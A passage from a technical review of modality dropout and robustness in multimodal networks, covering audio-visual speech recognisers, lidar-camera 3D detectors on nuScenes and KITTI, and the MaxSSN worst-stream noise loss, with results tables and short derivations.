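The student therefore has to infer what the missing frames would have contributed from neighbouring frames and the sound, and cannot drift towards the features of a sound-only network. A student trained from the same starting point without the second term had an error rate of 21.53% with complete video and 25.90% with no video. Distillation lowered these to 21.11% and 25.45%.

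That still left the student slightly behind the sound-only network when all the video was missing. For this case, Dai and colleagues switch on an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for sound alone, and bypass the video layers. This gives 24.94%, which is 0.19 points better than the sound-only network. Part of the improvement comes from additional augmented sound data. Without that data, a smaller adapter reached 25.35%. Using the adapter, like using the cascade, requires knowing that the video is missing.

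Dai and colleagues also built a cascade for these recordings. Its error rate was 22.54% with complete video and 28.15% without any, the latter three points worse than their sound-only network. The two-pass guarantee applies only to the cascade's own sound encoder, so it does not cover this comparison. Replacing a strong sound-only recogniser with a cascade can therefore still increase errors when video is missing.

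Dropping whole videos during training slightly improved Chang and colleagues' Conformer on complete input, but it raised the error rate in Dai and colleagues' tests from 21.14% to 22.08%. This may be because Chang and colleagues had far more training data and Dai and colleagues' living-room video is poor. Dai and colleagues report that dropout causes a milder shift towards sound on LRS2 and LRS3, whose video is much clearer, and works more like ordinary data augmentation there. The risk that dropout makes a model neglect video therefore depends on the data.

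### What neglect means for an attack on the sound

The linear model with two copies of the same number x shows why dropping only one stream has this effect. Let the sound have weight w₁ and the video w₂, and let the video be present with probability p. The sound always arrives, but with random noise of variance σ². If x has an average square of 1, the expected loss is

p(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (1 − p)(1 − w₁)² + σ²w₁².

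It is smallest when w₁ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + σ²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁. The weight on the sound falls as the sound gets noisier and rises as the video is dropped more often. With σ² = 0.25, raising the video's drop rate from 10% to 50% raises the weight on the sound from 0.29 to 0.67. Lip video is not the perfect copy that the model assumes, so only the direction of this change applies to real recognisers.

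An attacker who shifts the sound by ε changes this model's prediction by w₁ε. The higher drop rate more than doubles the effect of that attack and cuts the effect of an attack on the video by more than half. Training a recogniser to tolerate missing video can therefore make it more robust to attacks on the video but more vulnerable to attacks on the sound.

Dai and colleagues also write that a network that makes too little use of video becomes sensitive to disturbances in the speech. They tested this with a kind of babble noise that was not used in training.

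| Character error rate with new babble noise | 0 dB | −2.5 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.52 | 62.17 | 75.76 |
| Frames dropped in every example | 29.40 | 51.63 | 63.80 |
| Distillation and adapter | 26.67 | 44.97 | 55.65 |

As the noise grew louder, the distilled network's lead over the one with heavy dropout increased from 2.7 to 8.2 points, which fits the explanation that the distilled network uses the lips more. The comparison leaves out the recogniser trained without dropout, so it does not show how much of the weakness dropout caused. It also used recorded babble, not an attack computed from the network.

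### Dropping the sound instead

If dropping video makes a recogniser rely more on sound, dropping sound should make it rely more on video. Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*. They combined Whisper, a large recogniser for sound, with AV-HuBERT's video encoder. The two encoders work separately, and a decoder attends to the features of both as it writes the transcript. To drop a stream during training, they replaced its encoder's features with zeros. The table gives word error rates in babble as loud as the speech. Its last column averages Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

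| Both streams / sound only / video only, share of training | English | Four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper trained only on sound | 16.2 | 44.4 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 16.0 | 44.6 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 16.0 | 44.6 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 8.4 | 37.7 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 8.0 | 36.6 |

The recogniser gained almost nothing from video of the speaker's lips when it was trained without dropout or with only the video dropped. Dropping the audio 50% of the time during training halved its errors in English. When the audio is dropped, the recogniser has to transcribe from the lips alone, so it cannot reduce the loss by improving its use of sound.

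Freezing the video encoder also made the network use video. With a frozen encoder and no modality dropout, the error rate was 11.5% in English and 42.6% in the other languages. Dropout lowered these to 9.7% and 40.6%, a much smaller gain than it gave with a trainable video encoder.

Rouditchenko and colleagues chose these proportions for noisy speech and do not report how the best version performs without video. Results from Chang and colleagues' Conformer suggest that dropping sound during training weakens performance when video is missing. The version trained with sound sometimes dropped had the lowest error rate with complete video, 23.64%, but only equalled the sound-only baseline without video. The version trained with only video dropped did almost two points better without video. The choice of which stream to drop therefore depends on whether the designer expects bad sound or missing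 video.

*MoHAVE* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses dropped streams to train a speech recogniser to choose between specialised subnetworks, called experts. One group of experts handles sound and another handles video. When training removes the video from a clip, an extra loss term steers the clip to the sound experts, and when training removes the sound, the term steers it to the video experts. On complete clips, a learned router weights the two groups, giving the video experts more weight in loud noise. On noisy LRS3 speech, the large version had an average error rate of 4.5%, compared with 5.6% without the extra loss term. On clean speech, it was no better than AV-HuBERT.

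### Recognisers built on language models

Many recent systems convert the sound and the lip video into sequences of tokens and pass both to a large language model, which writes the transcript. *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier systems of this kind for processing the streams separately or combining them only superficially. A low error rate does not show that such a system uses the video. *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Lin and Harte, 2024) examined three older recognisers and found that a low word error rate does not guarantee a large benefit from video. It recommends also reporting how many decibels of noise reduction the video is worth.

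Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, measured the use of each stream in six recognisers, three of them built on language models. Their method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are pieces of sound and video. The researchers start with all pieces set to zero, restore them one at a time in random order, and record how much each piece changes the log-probability of the next token in the transcript. A piece's Shapley value φ is its average change over many orders. The share of the sound is then

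(sum of |φ| over the sound) / (sum of |φ| over both streams).

On clean LRS3 speech, sound's share was 63% to 73% in most recognisers. With babble at ten times the power of the speech, it fell to 38% to 46% in most of them. The systems built on language models shifted by 19 to 25 percentage points. Auto-AVSR, an older design that merges the streams with fixed weights, stayed at about 57% however noisy the sound was.

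These shares make the streams look more equal than they are. When Cappellazzo and colleagues removed the video from clean speech, the word error rates hardly changed. When they removed the sound, the error rates of most recognisers rose ten- to a hundredfold. The absolute values in the formula may partly explain the discrepancy. If one piece of video raises the log-probability by 0.1 and another lowers it by 0.1, their effects cancel, but the formula still adds 0.2 to the video's total. The shares are probably more useful for tracking how one recogniser responds to noise than for judging how much it needs each stream.

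Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that the balance between streams is a property of each architecture, but their results on LRS2, a dataset of BBC programmes, partly contradict this. In Whisper-Flamingo, the English predecessor of Rouditchenko and colleagues' system, sound had a share of 40% under the loudest babble on LRS3 but 88% on LRS2, probably because the system's video encoder had been adapted to LRS3. A designer would have to measure the balance again for each new kind of recording.

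They also consider a share of around 40% too high for such badly damaged sound, and AV-HuBERT's error rates support this view. With this level of babble, the audio-visual version had an error rate of 34.9%, while the lip-reading version, trained on the same amount of transcribed speech, reached 28.6% from video alone. Adding the damaged sound seems to have made the transcript worse, although the two versions differ in other details of their training. If a recogniser still relies on sound that is obviously ruined, there is little reason to expect it to rely less on an attacked recording that sounds normal.

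Training on each stream separately still helps newer systems cope without sound. *Omni-AVSR* (2025) trains one language-model-based recogniser on sound alone, video alone and both together, the same three cases as modality dropout. Without sound, the four recognisers trained only on the combined task almost entirely failed, while Omni-AVSR and AV-HuBERT did much better. However, this training did not make Omni-AVSR rely less on sound than the other systems built on language models when both streams were present. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that its reliance on sound stayed comparatively high on LRS3 at every noise level.

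In general-purpose audio-visual language models, which describe and answer questions about videos, the picture often dominates rather than the sound. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni described the clear sound of a helicopter that was visible in the video but not audible. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) traced the words such models generate back to their inputs. For the subjects of sentences written by the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, video accounted for 41% and sound for 5%, and the rest came from text and other components. An attacker would therefore have to target different streams in a speech recogniser and a video assistant.

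Some newer recognisers try to judge the quality of a stream before using it. *M2S-AVSR* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each moment of the video, based on how clear the picture is and how well the lips match the sound. The gate limits how much video reaches the decoder. The sound has no gate, because the design treats it as the stable foundation. If an attacker altered the sound so that it no longer matched the lips, the gate could suppress the video even though the video was intact.

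## Experiments on lidar and camera fusion for 3D object detection

A 3D object detector finds the cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle and gives each one a box with a position, size and heading. Most experiments on missing sensors use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and was recorded with six cameras and one lidar. The results below are for the 150 nuScenes validation scenes unless stated otherwise.

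The nuScenes benchmark has two main scores. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision over ten classes of object. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre, seen from above, is close enough to the true centre. The score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also takes account of errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

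NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − e)) / 10,

where each of the five errors e is capped at 1. Both scores appear here as percentages.

### Grids and object queries

The two detectors named BEVFusion both merge lidar and camera features on a bird's-eye-view grid. The lidar encoder sorts the points into small blocks of space and flattens these into the grid. The camera encoder must first estimate distance, so it predicts how likely various distances are for each position in the image. It then spreads the image features along the line of sight according to these probabilities and adds up the features that land in each cell. The network concatenates the two sensors' features in each cell and processes the grid with convolutional layers.

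*MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps these encoders but replaces concatenation with attention. Each cell has a learned query that collects features from the camera grid, the lidar grid or both. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) uses attention earlier, to build the two grids, so that data from both sensors goes through the same kind of encoder. It then averages the grids.

Other detectors use object queries instead of the shared grid, and each query may become one box. In the Cross Modal Transformer (CMT), each query starts from a point in 3D space and attends to a single list of image and lidar features. Every feature includes an encoding of its position. A lidar feature's position is one place on the ground, but an image feature's position is a series of points along a line of sight, because the object could be at any of those distances.

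Detectors rely on lidar for distance. In *Cross Modal Transformer*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their detector with cameras alone, lidar alone and both together. On the nuScenes test set, the average position error was 0.616 metres with cameras, 0.286 with lidar and 0.279 with both. Adding cameras to lidar hardly improved the positions, but it raised mAP from 65.3 to 72.0, so the cameras mainly help to find and recognise objects.

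### What happens when one sensor is blank

If the lidar fails in BEVFusion, the software fills the lidar channels with zeros. The camera channels still contain features, but these are smeared along the lines of sight wherever the predicted distances are uncertain. The later layers were trained with lidar channels that always marked exact positions, so there was little pressure to learn to locate objects from the smeared features. If the cameras fail instead, the lidar channels still mark the positions and the detector finds most objects.

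UniBEV needs no placeholder because it averages only the available grids. This is the same rule as (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which solved the problem of two identical streams in the linear model. UniBEV's standard version learns a pair of weights for each channel instead of weighting both sensors equally. If a channel gives lidar a weight of 0.7 and cameras 0.3, losing the lidar raises the camera weight to 1. After training, the weights over all 256 channels added up to 149.9 for lidar and 106.1 for cameras.

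CMT can omit the missing sensor's features. Attention weights always sum to 1, so the remaining features receive all the weight. The computation still works, but the queries may have learned to take positions only from lidar features. TransFusion, another query-based detector, fails at an earlier step without lidar, because it places its queries where the lidar features respond strongly and uses the images only to refine the boxes.

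Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared many detectors under these failures. Six were trained without dropped sensors: TransFusion, both BEVFusions, DeepInteraction, UniTR and SparseFusion. These six scored between 53.9 and 61.6 mAP with the cameras blank, but at most 0.2 with the lidar blank. A CMT trained only on cameras reaches 40.6 mAP, so images alone can support much better detection than that.

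### Detectors trained with dropped sensors

Yan and colleagues train CMT with a version of modality dropout they call masked-modal training, in which the network receives only lidar in 25% of training examples, only cameras in another 25%, and both in the rest. Ge and colleagues start from a MetaBEV already trained on both sensors and continue training it on both, on lidar alone or on cameras alone, each a third of the time. Its attention layers skip the missing grid. Wang and colleagues remove one sensor's grid in half of UniBEV's training examples, choosing lidar and cameras equally often. UniBEV's weighted average then passes on the remaining grid unchanged.

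In *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024) train MEFormer, a detector based on CMT. For every training example, they run the decoder on both sensors, on lidar alone and on cameras alone, and add the three losses, rather than dropping sensors at random. This is a paired loss like the one Gu and colleagues used for chest scans. The large encoders run only once per example, so only the decoder requires extra computation.

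The table gives mAP, then NDS. The results for BEVFusion trained with dropped sensors come from Yan and colleagues, who used masked-modal training and rounded the figures.

| Detector | Dropped sensors in training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | No | 68.5 / 71.4 | 61.8 / 67.5 | 0.5 / 7.1 |
| CMT | No | 69.1 / 72.6 | 48.7 / 60.3 | 0.0 / 7.3 |
| MetaBEV | No | 67.4 / 71.0 | 62.4 / 68.2 | 2.9 / 9.8 |
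| BEVFusion | Yes | 68 / 72 | 63 / 68 | 32 / 40 |
| CMT | Yes | 70.3 / 72.9 | 61.7 / 68.1 | 38.3 / 44.7 |
| MetaBEV | Yes | 68.0 / 71.5 | 63.6 / 69.2 | 39.0 / 42.6 |
| UniBEV | Yes | 64.2 / 68.5 | 58.2 / 65.3 | 35.0 / 42.4 |
| MEFormer | All three cases every time | 71.5 / 73.9 | 63.6 / 69.5 | 42.5 / 48.0 |
| CMT, trained on one sensor | – | – | 62.4 / 68.6 | 40.6 / 46.0 |
| UniBEV, trained on one sensor | – | – | 57.8 / 65.2 | 36.9 / 44.3 |

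Dropping sensors during training closed about 95% of CMT's gap to each of its single-sensor baselines. UniBEV slightly beat its lidar baseline but fell 1.9 points short of its camera baseline. UniBEV's scores are lower overall, partly because Wang and colleagues trained it without data augmentation. MEFormer beat both single-sensor versions of CMT, by 1.2 points with lidar and 1.9 with cameras. A fusion network given only one sensor can therefore match or even beat a network specialised for that sensor, which the text-and-image networks in Sui and colleagues' study did not do.

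MetaBEV is harder to judge. Without lidar, it has an NDS of 42.6, compared with 41.2 for a BEVFusion trained only on cameras. But when Ge and colleagues trained MetaBEV on cameras alone, it reached 49.4 mAP, ten points more than the fusion network without lidar. The other camera detectors in their comparison score between 35.6 and 41.7, so the training settings may have differed in some way unrelated to fusion.

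None of these detectors became less accurate on complete input. CMT gained 1.2 mAP points and MetaBEV gained 0.6, although some of MetaBEV's gain may come from the additional training. Losing one of the six cameras lowers CMT's NDS by only 0.7 points on average.

### Separating the training from the architecture

The clearest evidence on modality dropout comes from training the same architecture with and without it. In tests without lidar, modality dropout raised CMT's mAP by 38.3 points and MetaBEV's by 36.1. An architecture that can run without a sensor doesn't necessarily perform well without it. MetaBEV's attention layers can process camera input alone, with no placeholder for lidar, but the detector scored only 2.9 mAP on cameras alone when it had never trained that way.

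Modality dropout helps much less when the cameras are missing than when the lidar is. It added 1.2 points to MetaBEV's lidar-only score, because the detector already worked nearly as well with only lidar input as one trained on lidar alone. CMT gained 13.0 points, so its queries had depended on the images more than MetaBEV's grid had.

To compare architectures, Wang and colleagues retrained BEVFusion and MetaBEV under the same conditions and drop rates as UniBEV. They had to reimplement MetaBEV because its code was not public. They also tried three ways of merging the grids in UniBEV. The table gives mAP.

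| Detector, all trained with dropped sensors | Both | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
| MetaBEV | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| UniBEV, concatenation with zeros | 63.8 | 57.6 | 34.4 |
| UniBEV, plain average | 64.1 | 57.6 | 35.1 |
| UniBEV, learned channel weights | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

Wang and colleagues expected zeros to harm the detector, but the effect in their results is small. Averaging beats concatenation by 0.7 points without lidar, and learned weights beat averaging by 0.6 without cameras. Another training run might change gaps this small.

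The camera encoder matters far more. UniBEV is 9.1 points ahead of MetaBEV when only the cameras work, but nearly all of that gap exists before any fusion. A detector trained on cameras alone with the distance-predicting method that MetaBEV and BEVFusion use scored 28.1, compared with 36.9 for UniBEV's camera branch. UniBEV contains a better camera detector, and dropping sensors during training brings its camera-only score close to that detector's.

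In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) froze BEVFusion's encoders, so modality dropout could change only the remaining layers. They trained those layers on a shuffled mixture containing each example with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone. Their best version averages the two sensors' features when both are present and otherwise passes on the available sensor's features, without a placeholder for the missing ones. mAP rose from 56.4 to 64.5 with lidar only and from 1.1 to 20.0 with cameras only, well short of the 32 that Yan and colleagues obtained with BEVFusion using cameras only. The frozen camera encoder is a likely reason for this gap, since it had learned its features while lidar was always available and could not improve its distance estimates afterwards. Essl and colleagues instead suggest that UniBEV does better on cameras because of the attention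 it uses to build the camera grid.

MEFormer keeps CMT's decoder, so comparing the two models also measures how its three passes differ from random dropping. With one sensor missing, MEFormer uses no other new component, and it beats CMT by 1.9 points with lidar alone and 4.2 with cameras alone. On complete input, the three passes added 1.0 point, and a module that combines the boxes from all three added another 0.2. The paired loss therefore brought a much larger gain here than in Gu and colleagues' medical experiments.

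### Dropping the right sensor

Wang and colleagues also varied which sensor they dropped, always removing one of them in half of the training examples.

| Training with cameras only | Training with lidar only | mAP, both | mAP, lidar only | mAP, cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
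| 0% | 50% | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

To make a network use its weaker stream, training has to remove the dominant one. A detector never trained on cameras alone reaches only 3.0 with just camera input, even though half of its training examples had a missing sensor, while one never trained on lidar alone still reaches 45.5 with just lidar. Rouditchenko and colleagues found the same pattern in speech, where dropping only the video did not teach the recogniser to use it.

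Training requires few camera-only examples. Using cameras alone 12.5% of the time brings the camera-only score to 33.2, and increasing that share to 50% adds only 2.8 points. Dropping only cameras during training lowers the score on complete input to 60.8, the worst complete-input result in the table.

### Choosing an expert for each object

Park and colleagues' detector, MoME, has three decoders, called experts, for lidar, cameras and both together. A router assigns each object query to one of them. In the first stage of training, all three experts process every example with no sensor dropped. In the second stage, Park and colleagues freeze the experts and train only the router, dropping the lidar a third of the time and the cameras another third. The router learns to choose the expert that does not need the missing sensor.

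MoME therefore builds on modality dropout, although it uses random drops only to train the router. Its experts share their weights and learn from fixed subsets of the sensors, much as MEFormer's decoder does. MoME scores 71.2 mAP with both sensors, which is close to MEFormer's result, and matches MEFormer exactly with lidar only (63.6) and cameras only (42.5). This suggests that training on each subset produces the tolerance of a missing sensor and that the router adds little in this case. A simple check for a missing sensor could choose the right expert just as well.

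The router is more useful when a sensor fails only in part. When Park and colleagues restricted the lidar to the 120 degrees in front of the car, MoME scored 50.6 and CMT scored 43.9. Neither model had been trained on this failure. The router uses only the features near each query, so it can send objects behind the car to the camera expert and treat those in front differently. In this test it sent 62% of the queries to the camera expert. When the router used features from the whole scene, MoME kept a smaller share of its score under sensor failures than CMT did.

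MoME's router is trained on blank sensors, so nothing in its training teaches it to avoid a sensor that delivers plausible but altered data. In simulated fog, it sent 99% of the queries to the expert that uses both sensors. That may have been the best choice, since MoME still scored 67.9. *SARFusion* (2026) develops the same idea by adding an estimate of each sensor's reliability across the whole scene.

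### Filling short gaps from memory

All of these methods rely on at least one working sensor. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) is also designed for moments when both fail. It adds a module to a trained detector, whose weights stay frozen. The module stores each sensor's features from the last six frames. When a sensor drops out, the module predicts how that sensor's features have changed since the previous frame and adds this change to the stored features. It also estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each location, then corrects the prediction using the other sensor's features, giving less weight to uncertain locations.

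ModalPatch trains on data with no missing sensors, so the true features are always available as a target. In the tests, each sensor is independently missing in 10%, 30% or 50% of frames, so both are missing in 1%, 9% or 25%. The table gives mAP without and with ModalPatch.

| Detector | No loss | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
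| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 → 68.7 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |

At the highest rate, ModalPatch added 3.7 points to BEVFusion, the only one of the four detectors trained without dropped sensors, and 10.8 to 17.0 points to the other three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the module helps less when the underlying detector is poor at using one sensor. ModalPatch therefore looks more like an addition to modality dropout than a replacement for it.

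The gains for CMT should be treated with some caution, however. With cameras alone and no further losses, Li and colleagues measured 0.26 mAP for the released CMT, whereas Yan and colleagues reported 38.3, a figure that Park and colleagues reproduced. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to CMT's reliance on lidar. A more likely cause is that they filled the missing lidar with zeros, while Yan and colleagues tested CMT with image features only, though the two groups may also have used different weights. If the zeros caused the failure, a detector can lose nearly all its tolerance of a missing sensor when the software fills the gap differently than in training. ModalPatch's gains for CMT would then be overstated, since it replaces the unfamiliar zeros with something close to normal features. UniBEV avoids this problem because it has its own way of handling missing sensors, so the gains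 of 3.0 to 10.8 points for UniBEV are the better guide.

Memory suits short interruptions. When a sensor stays off, the module stores its own predictions as if they were measurements, and their errors can build up.

Other recent work mostly extends dropping or adds to it:

- *CCF* (2026) found that dropping whole sensors, as in CMT, helped only a little when a detector met new conditions such as rain or night. Hiding complementary parts of both sensors' data worked better.
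- *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes pretraining in which a detector learns to reconstruct a missing sensor's features from the other sensor.
- Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, leave the original detector unchanged and add a small module that corrects the merged grid. It improved results under camera dropout by 1.2%, which is modest, but camera loss leaves less to recover.

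### The cost of losing lidar

Even after training with dropped sensors, detectors lose much more accuracy without lidar than without cameras. CMT, MetaBEV, UniBEV and MEFormer lose between 29.0 and 32.0 mAP points without lidar, and between 4.4 and 8.6 without cameras. *MambaFusion* (2026) found the same pattern with a drop rate of only 0.15. Its detector kept 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras.

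The reason lies in how a camera forms an image. An object of width W at distance Z appears with a width of

w = f · W / Z

pixels, where f depends on the lens and sensor. Doubling both W and Z leaves w unchanged, so a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. If two scenes with different distances produce the same images, a network that receives only those images must give the same answer for both. It will be wrong about at least one of them, whatever its weights and however it was trained.

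Training can still improve the estimates. Cars have typical widths and objects usually stand on the road, so a network can learn which distance is most likely. But the error grows with distance. If a car's width is uncertain by 10%, so is the distance calculated from it. That is an error of 1.5 metres at 15 metres, which is within the 2-metre and 4-metre limits used in nuScenes, but 3.5 metres at 35 metres, which is within only the 4-metre limit.

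Results by distance fit this explanation. Cha and colleagues report that PETR, a camera detector, scored 53.1 mAP for objects within 20 metres and 14.5 for those beyond 30 metres. A lidar-only version of TransFusion fell from 77.5 to 34.3. Lidar detection also gets worse with distance because fewer beams hit each object, but TransFusion kept 44% of its short-range score, while PETR kept only 27%.

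Lidar features reconstructed from an image can contain only what the image and the training data suggest, so the missing distances have to come from another measurement. ModalPatch uses earlier lidar scans, so it can recover more than a camera-only detector during a short lidar failure. Radar, cameras with overlapping views, or images taken at different moments can also provide information about distance.

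### An early driving policy

In some driving systems, camera images are the dominant stream rather than lidar. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* used reinforcement learning to train networks to steer and accelerate in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The networks received colour images, laser distance readings and physical measurements such as speed and track position. The images made up 87.9% of the merged features.

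Training sampled the seven non-empty subsets of the three streams with equal probability, so all three were present in only a seventh of draws. Missing features were replaced with zeros, and the rest were scaled up in proportion to how many were missing. If only the images were dropped, the remaining features were multiplied by about 8.

This training let the car drive even when both the images and the laser were blocked. Without it, performance fell sharply when the images disappeared, and ordinary dropout did not prevent this. The task was easier than 3D detection, however, because the track had no other cars or obstacles and the physical measurements included the car's position relative to the centre line.

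In the same experiment, mild Gaussian noise lowered the score by 9.8% with sensor dropout and by 51.7% in the comparison system. But that system consisted of three single-sensor networks and a controller that chose between them, so the difference cannot be credited to dropout alone.

Another measurement, more relevant to attacks, compares how strongly the network's actions respond to small changes in the images and in all other inputs. A ratio of 1 means that both groups matter equally. In the training environment, sensor dropout lowered the ratio from 1.65 to 1.28 with one learning algorithm and from 1.46 to 1.17 with another, so the network relied more evenly on its inputs. However, the ratio does not indicate whether the response to either group became weaker, which matters because an attacker who controls one sensor benefits from a strong response to that sensor, regardless of the response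 to the others.

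## Experiments with noise in a single stream

Unlike a missing stream, which should get zero weight, a noisy stream should be weighted according to how noisy it is, and the network has to estimate the noise from values that look usable.

Suppose a lidar and a camera each measure the distance to a car, with independent errors of variance 1 for the lidar and v for the camera. In normal operation v is also 1, so averaging the two measurements is best. A network trained with dropped sensors can learn to average the measurements when both are present and to use the lidar alone when the camera is missing. The table gives the variance of the final error if the camera becomes noisier after training.

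| Camera's error variance v | Average both | Ignore the camera | Best weighting | Best weight on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Camera missing | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging is still better than ignoring the camera at v = 2, but worse once v exceeds 3. The best weight for the camera is 1/(1 + v), so the network would have to estimate v for each input. Training with dropped sensors covers only v = 1 and a missing camera, so it doesn't reward the network for estimating v.

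Noise is harder to handle well than missing input, but it does not always do more damage. In ModDrop's tests, pepper noise reduced accuracy far less than hidden inputs did. Ge and colleagues used BEVFusion to label roads, crossings and pavements on a map. Its average Jaccard index fell from 62.3% to 4.1% when all six camera images were black, but only to 25.8% when all six contained random noise. This BEVFusion had not been trained with missing cameras, so black images, like noisy ones, were absent from its training.

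### A loss for the worst stream

The linear model that Kim and Ghosh used to show lopsided reliance also shows how training can correct it. As before, β₁ and β₂ are the weights on the camera's and the lidar's private information, and the weights g₁ and g₂ on the two copies of the shared quantity z₃ must sum to β₃. Now add independent noise of variance σ² to everything that one sensor records. The expected squared error is

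σ²(β₁² + g₁²) if the camera is noisy, and σ²(β₂² + g₂²) if the lidar is.

Kim and Ghosh minimise the larger of these errors. Their general version, the MaxSSN loss (for "maximum single source noise"), is

max over i of L(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, x_K)),

where εᵢ is random noise in stream i. For the linear model, the best weights are

g₁ = (β₃/2) · (1 + (β₂² − β₁²)/β₃²) and g₂ = β₃ − g₁,

as long as β₁² and β₂² differ by less than β₃². These weights make the two errors equal. If the difference is larger, the sensor with the more important private information gets no weight on z₃ at all, since noise in that sensor already does the most damage.

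With β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = 10, splitting the shared weight evenly gives an error of 29σ² when the camera is noisy and 61σ² when the lidar is noisy. The formula gives the camera more of the shared weight (g₁ = 6.6, g₂ = 3.4), which makes both errors 47.6σ². Predictions on clean data are perfect with either split.

Ordinary noise augmentation, which adds noise to all streams at once, leads to the even split because it minimises g₁² + g₂². Dropping both streams equally often also weights the two copies of z₃ equally, however much private information each sensor carries. Neither method accounts for how badly noise in a sensor's private information already hurts the prediction.

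This loss takes the maximum over streams, but the noise within each stream is still random, so the loss does not cover the single-stream attack. In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh replace the noise with an attacker's change of up to ε in each input of a linear classifier. The attacker can move the classifier's score by up to ε(|β₁| + |g₁|) through the camera or ε(|β₂| + |g₂|) through the lidar. With the numbers above, the best split is g₁ = 7 and g₂ = 3, which limits the change in score to 9ε for an attack on either stream.

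Kim and Ghosh conclude that when the sensors' private contributions are reasonably balanced, training against attacks on all streams at once protects equally well. This seems to overstate the protection, because with both streams under attack, the total shift is 18ε for every split with non-negative weights. Such training therefore does not favor a split of 7 and 3 over one of 0 and 10, even though the latter would let an attacker shift the score by 16ε through the lidar. They did not attack a deep network and list this as future work.

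### Training a detector with the loss

In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which features hold shared information, so the weights cannot be set by formula. Kim and Ghosh instead alternate between clean and noisy training steps:

1. Update the network on a clean batch.
2. Take another batch and make one copy for each stream, with noise in that stream only.
3. Compute the loss on every copy and find the largest.
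4. Update the network to reduce that loss.

With K streams, a noisy step needs K forward passes to compare the losses but only one backward pass. A version that uses less compute skips the comparison and adds noise to each stream in turn, such as the camera in one noisy step and the lidar in the next.

They tested both versions on AVOD, a detector that combines a camera image with a bird's-eye view of the lidar points. The detector had to find cars in KITTI, a driving dataset, with 3,712 frames for training and 3,769 for validation. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 191 for pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, and 15 centimetres for lidar coordinates. The table gives 3D average precision in percent for the standard AVOD, which averages the two sensors' features. Each noisy score is the lower of two results, one with noise only in the camera image and one with noise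 only in the lidar points.

| Training | Clean, easy | Clean, moderate | Noisy, easy | Noisy, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.41 | 72.74 | 47.41 | 41.84 |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 75.96 | 66.68 | 61.53 | 52.72 |
| Noise in the worst sensor | 76.28 | 67.10 | 71.65 | 62.14 |
| Noise in each sensor in turn | 77.46 | 67.61 | 71.66 | 57.61 |

For easy cars, training on the worst sensor recovered most of the precision lost to noise and barely lowered precision on clean data. It also reduced the gap between the detector's scores with a noisy camera and with a noisy lidar from 26.7 points to 3.7.

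At moderate difficulty, however, precision on clean data fell by 5.6 points. Kim and Ghosh write that the method preserves clean performance, apart from a small decrease in moderate detection from the bird's-eye view (6.9 points), and they attribute the decrease to the difficulty of isolating shared features. Part of the drop may come from how KITTI calculated average precision at the time. It used only 11 recall levels, so a detector that just missed one could lose several points. All three kinds of noise training lowered the moderate score by a similar amount, so the drop is probably not specific to the worst-sensor loss.

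The advantage of this loss also depends on how the network merges its streams. Kim and Ghosh designed a fusion layer that learns which channels from each sensor to combine and penalises combinations of many channels. They also tried plain concatenation, training the network on clean data first and then adjusting only the later layers on noisy data. The table gives the scores for easy cars with noisy input.

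| Training | Mean | Learned channel mixing | Concatenation |
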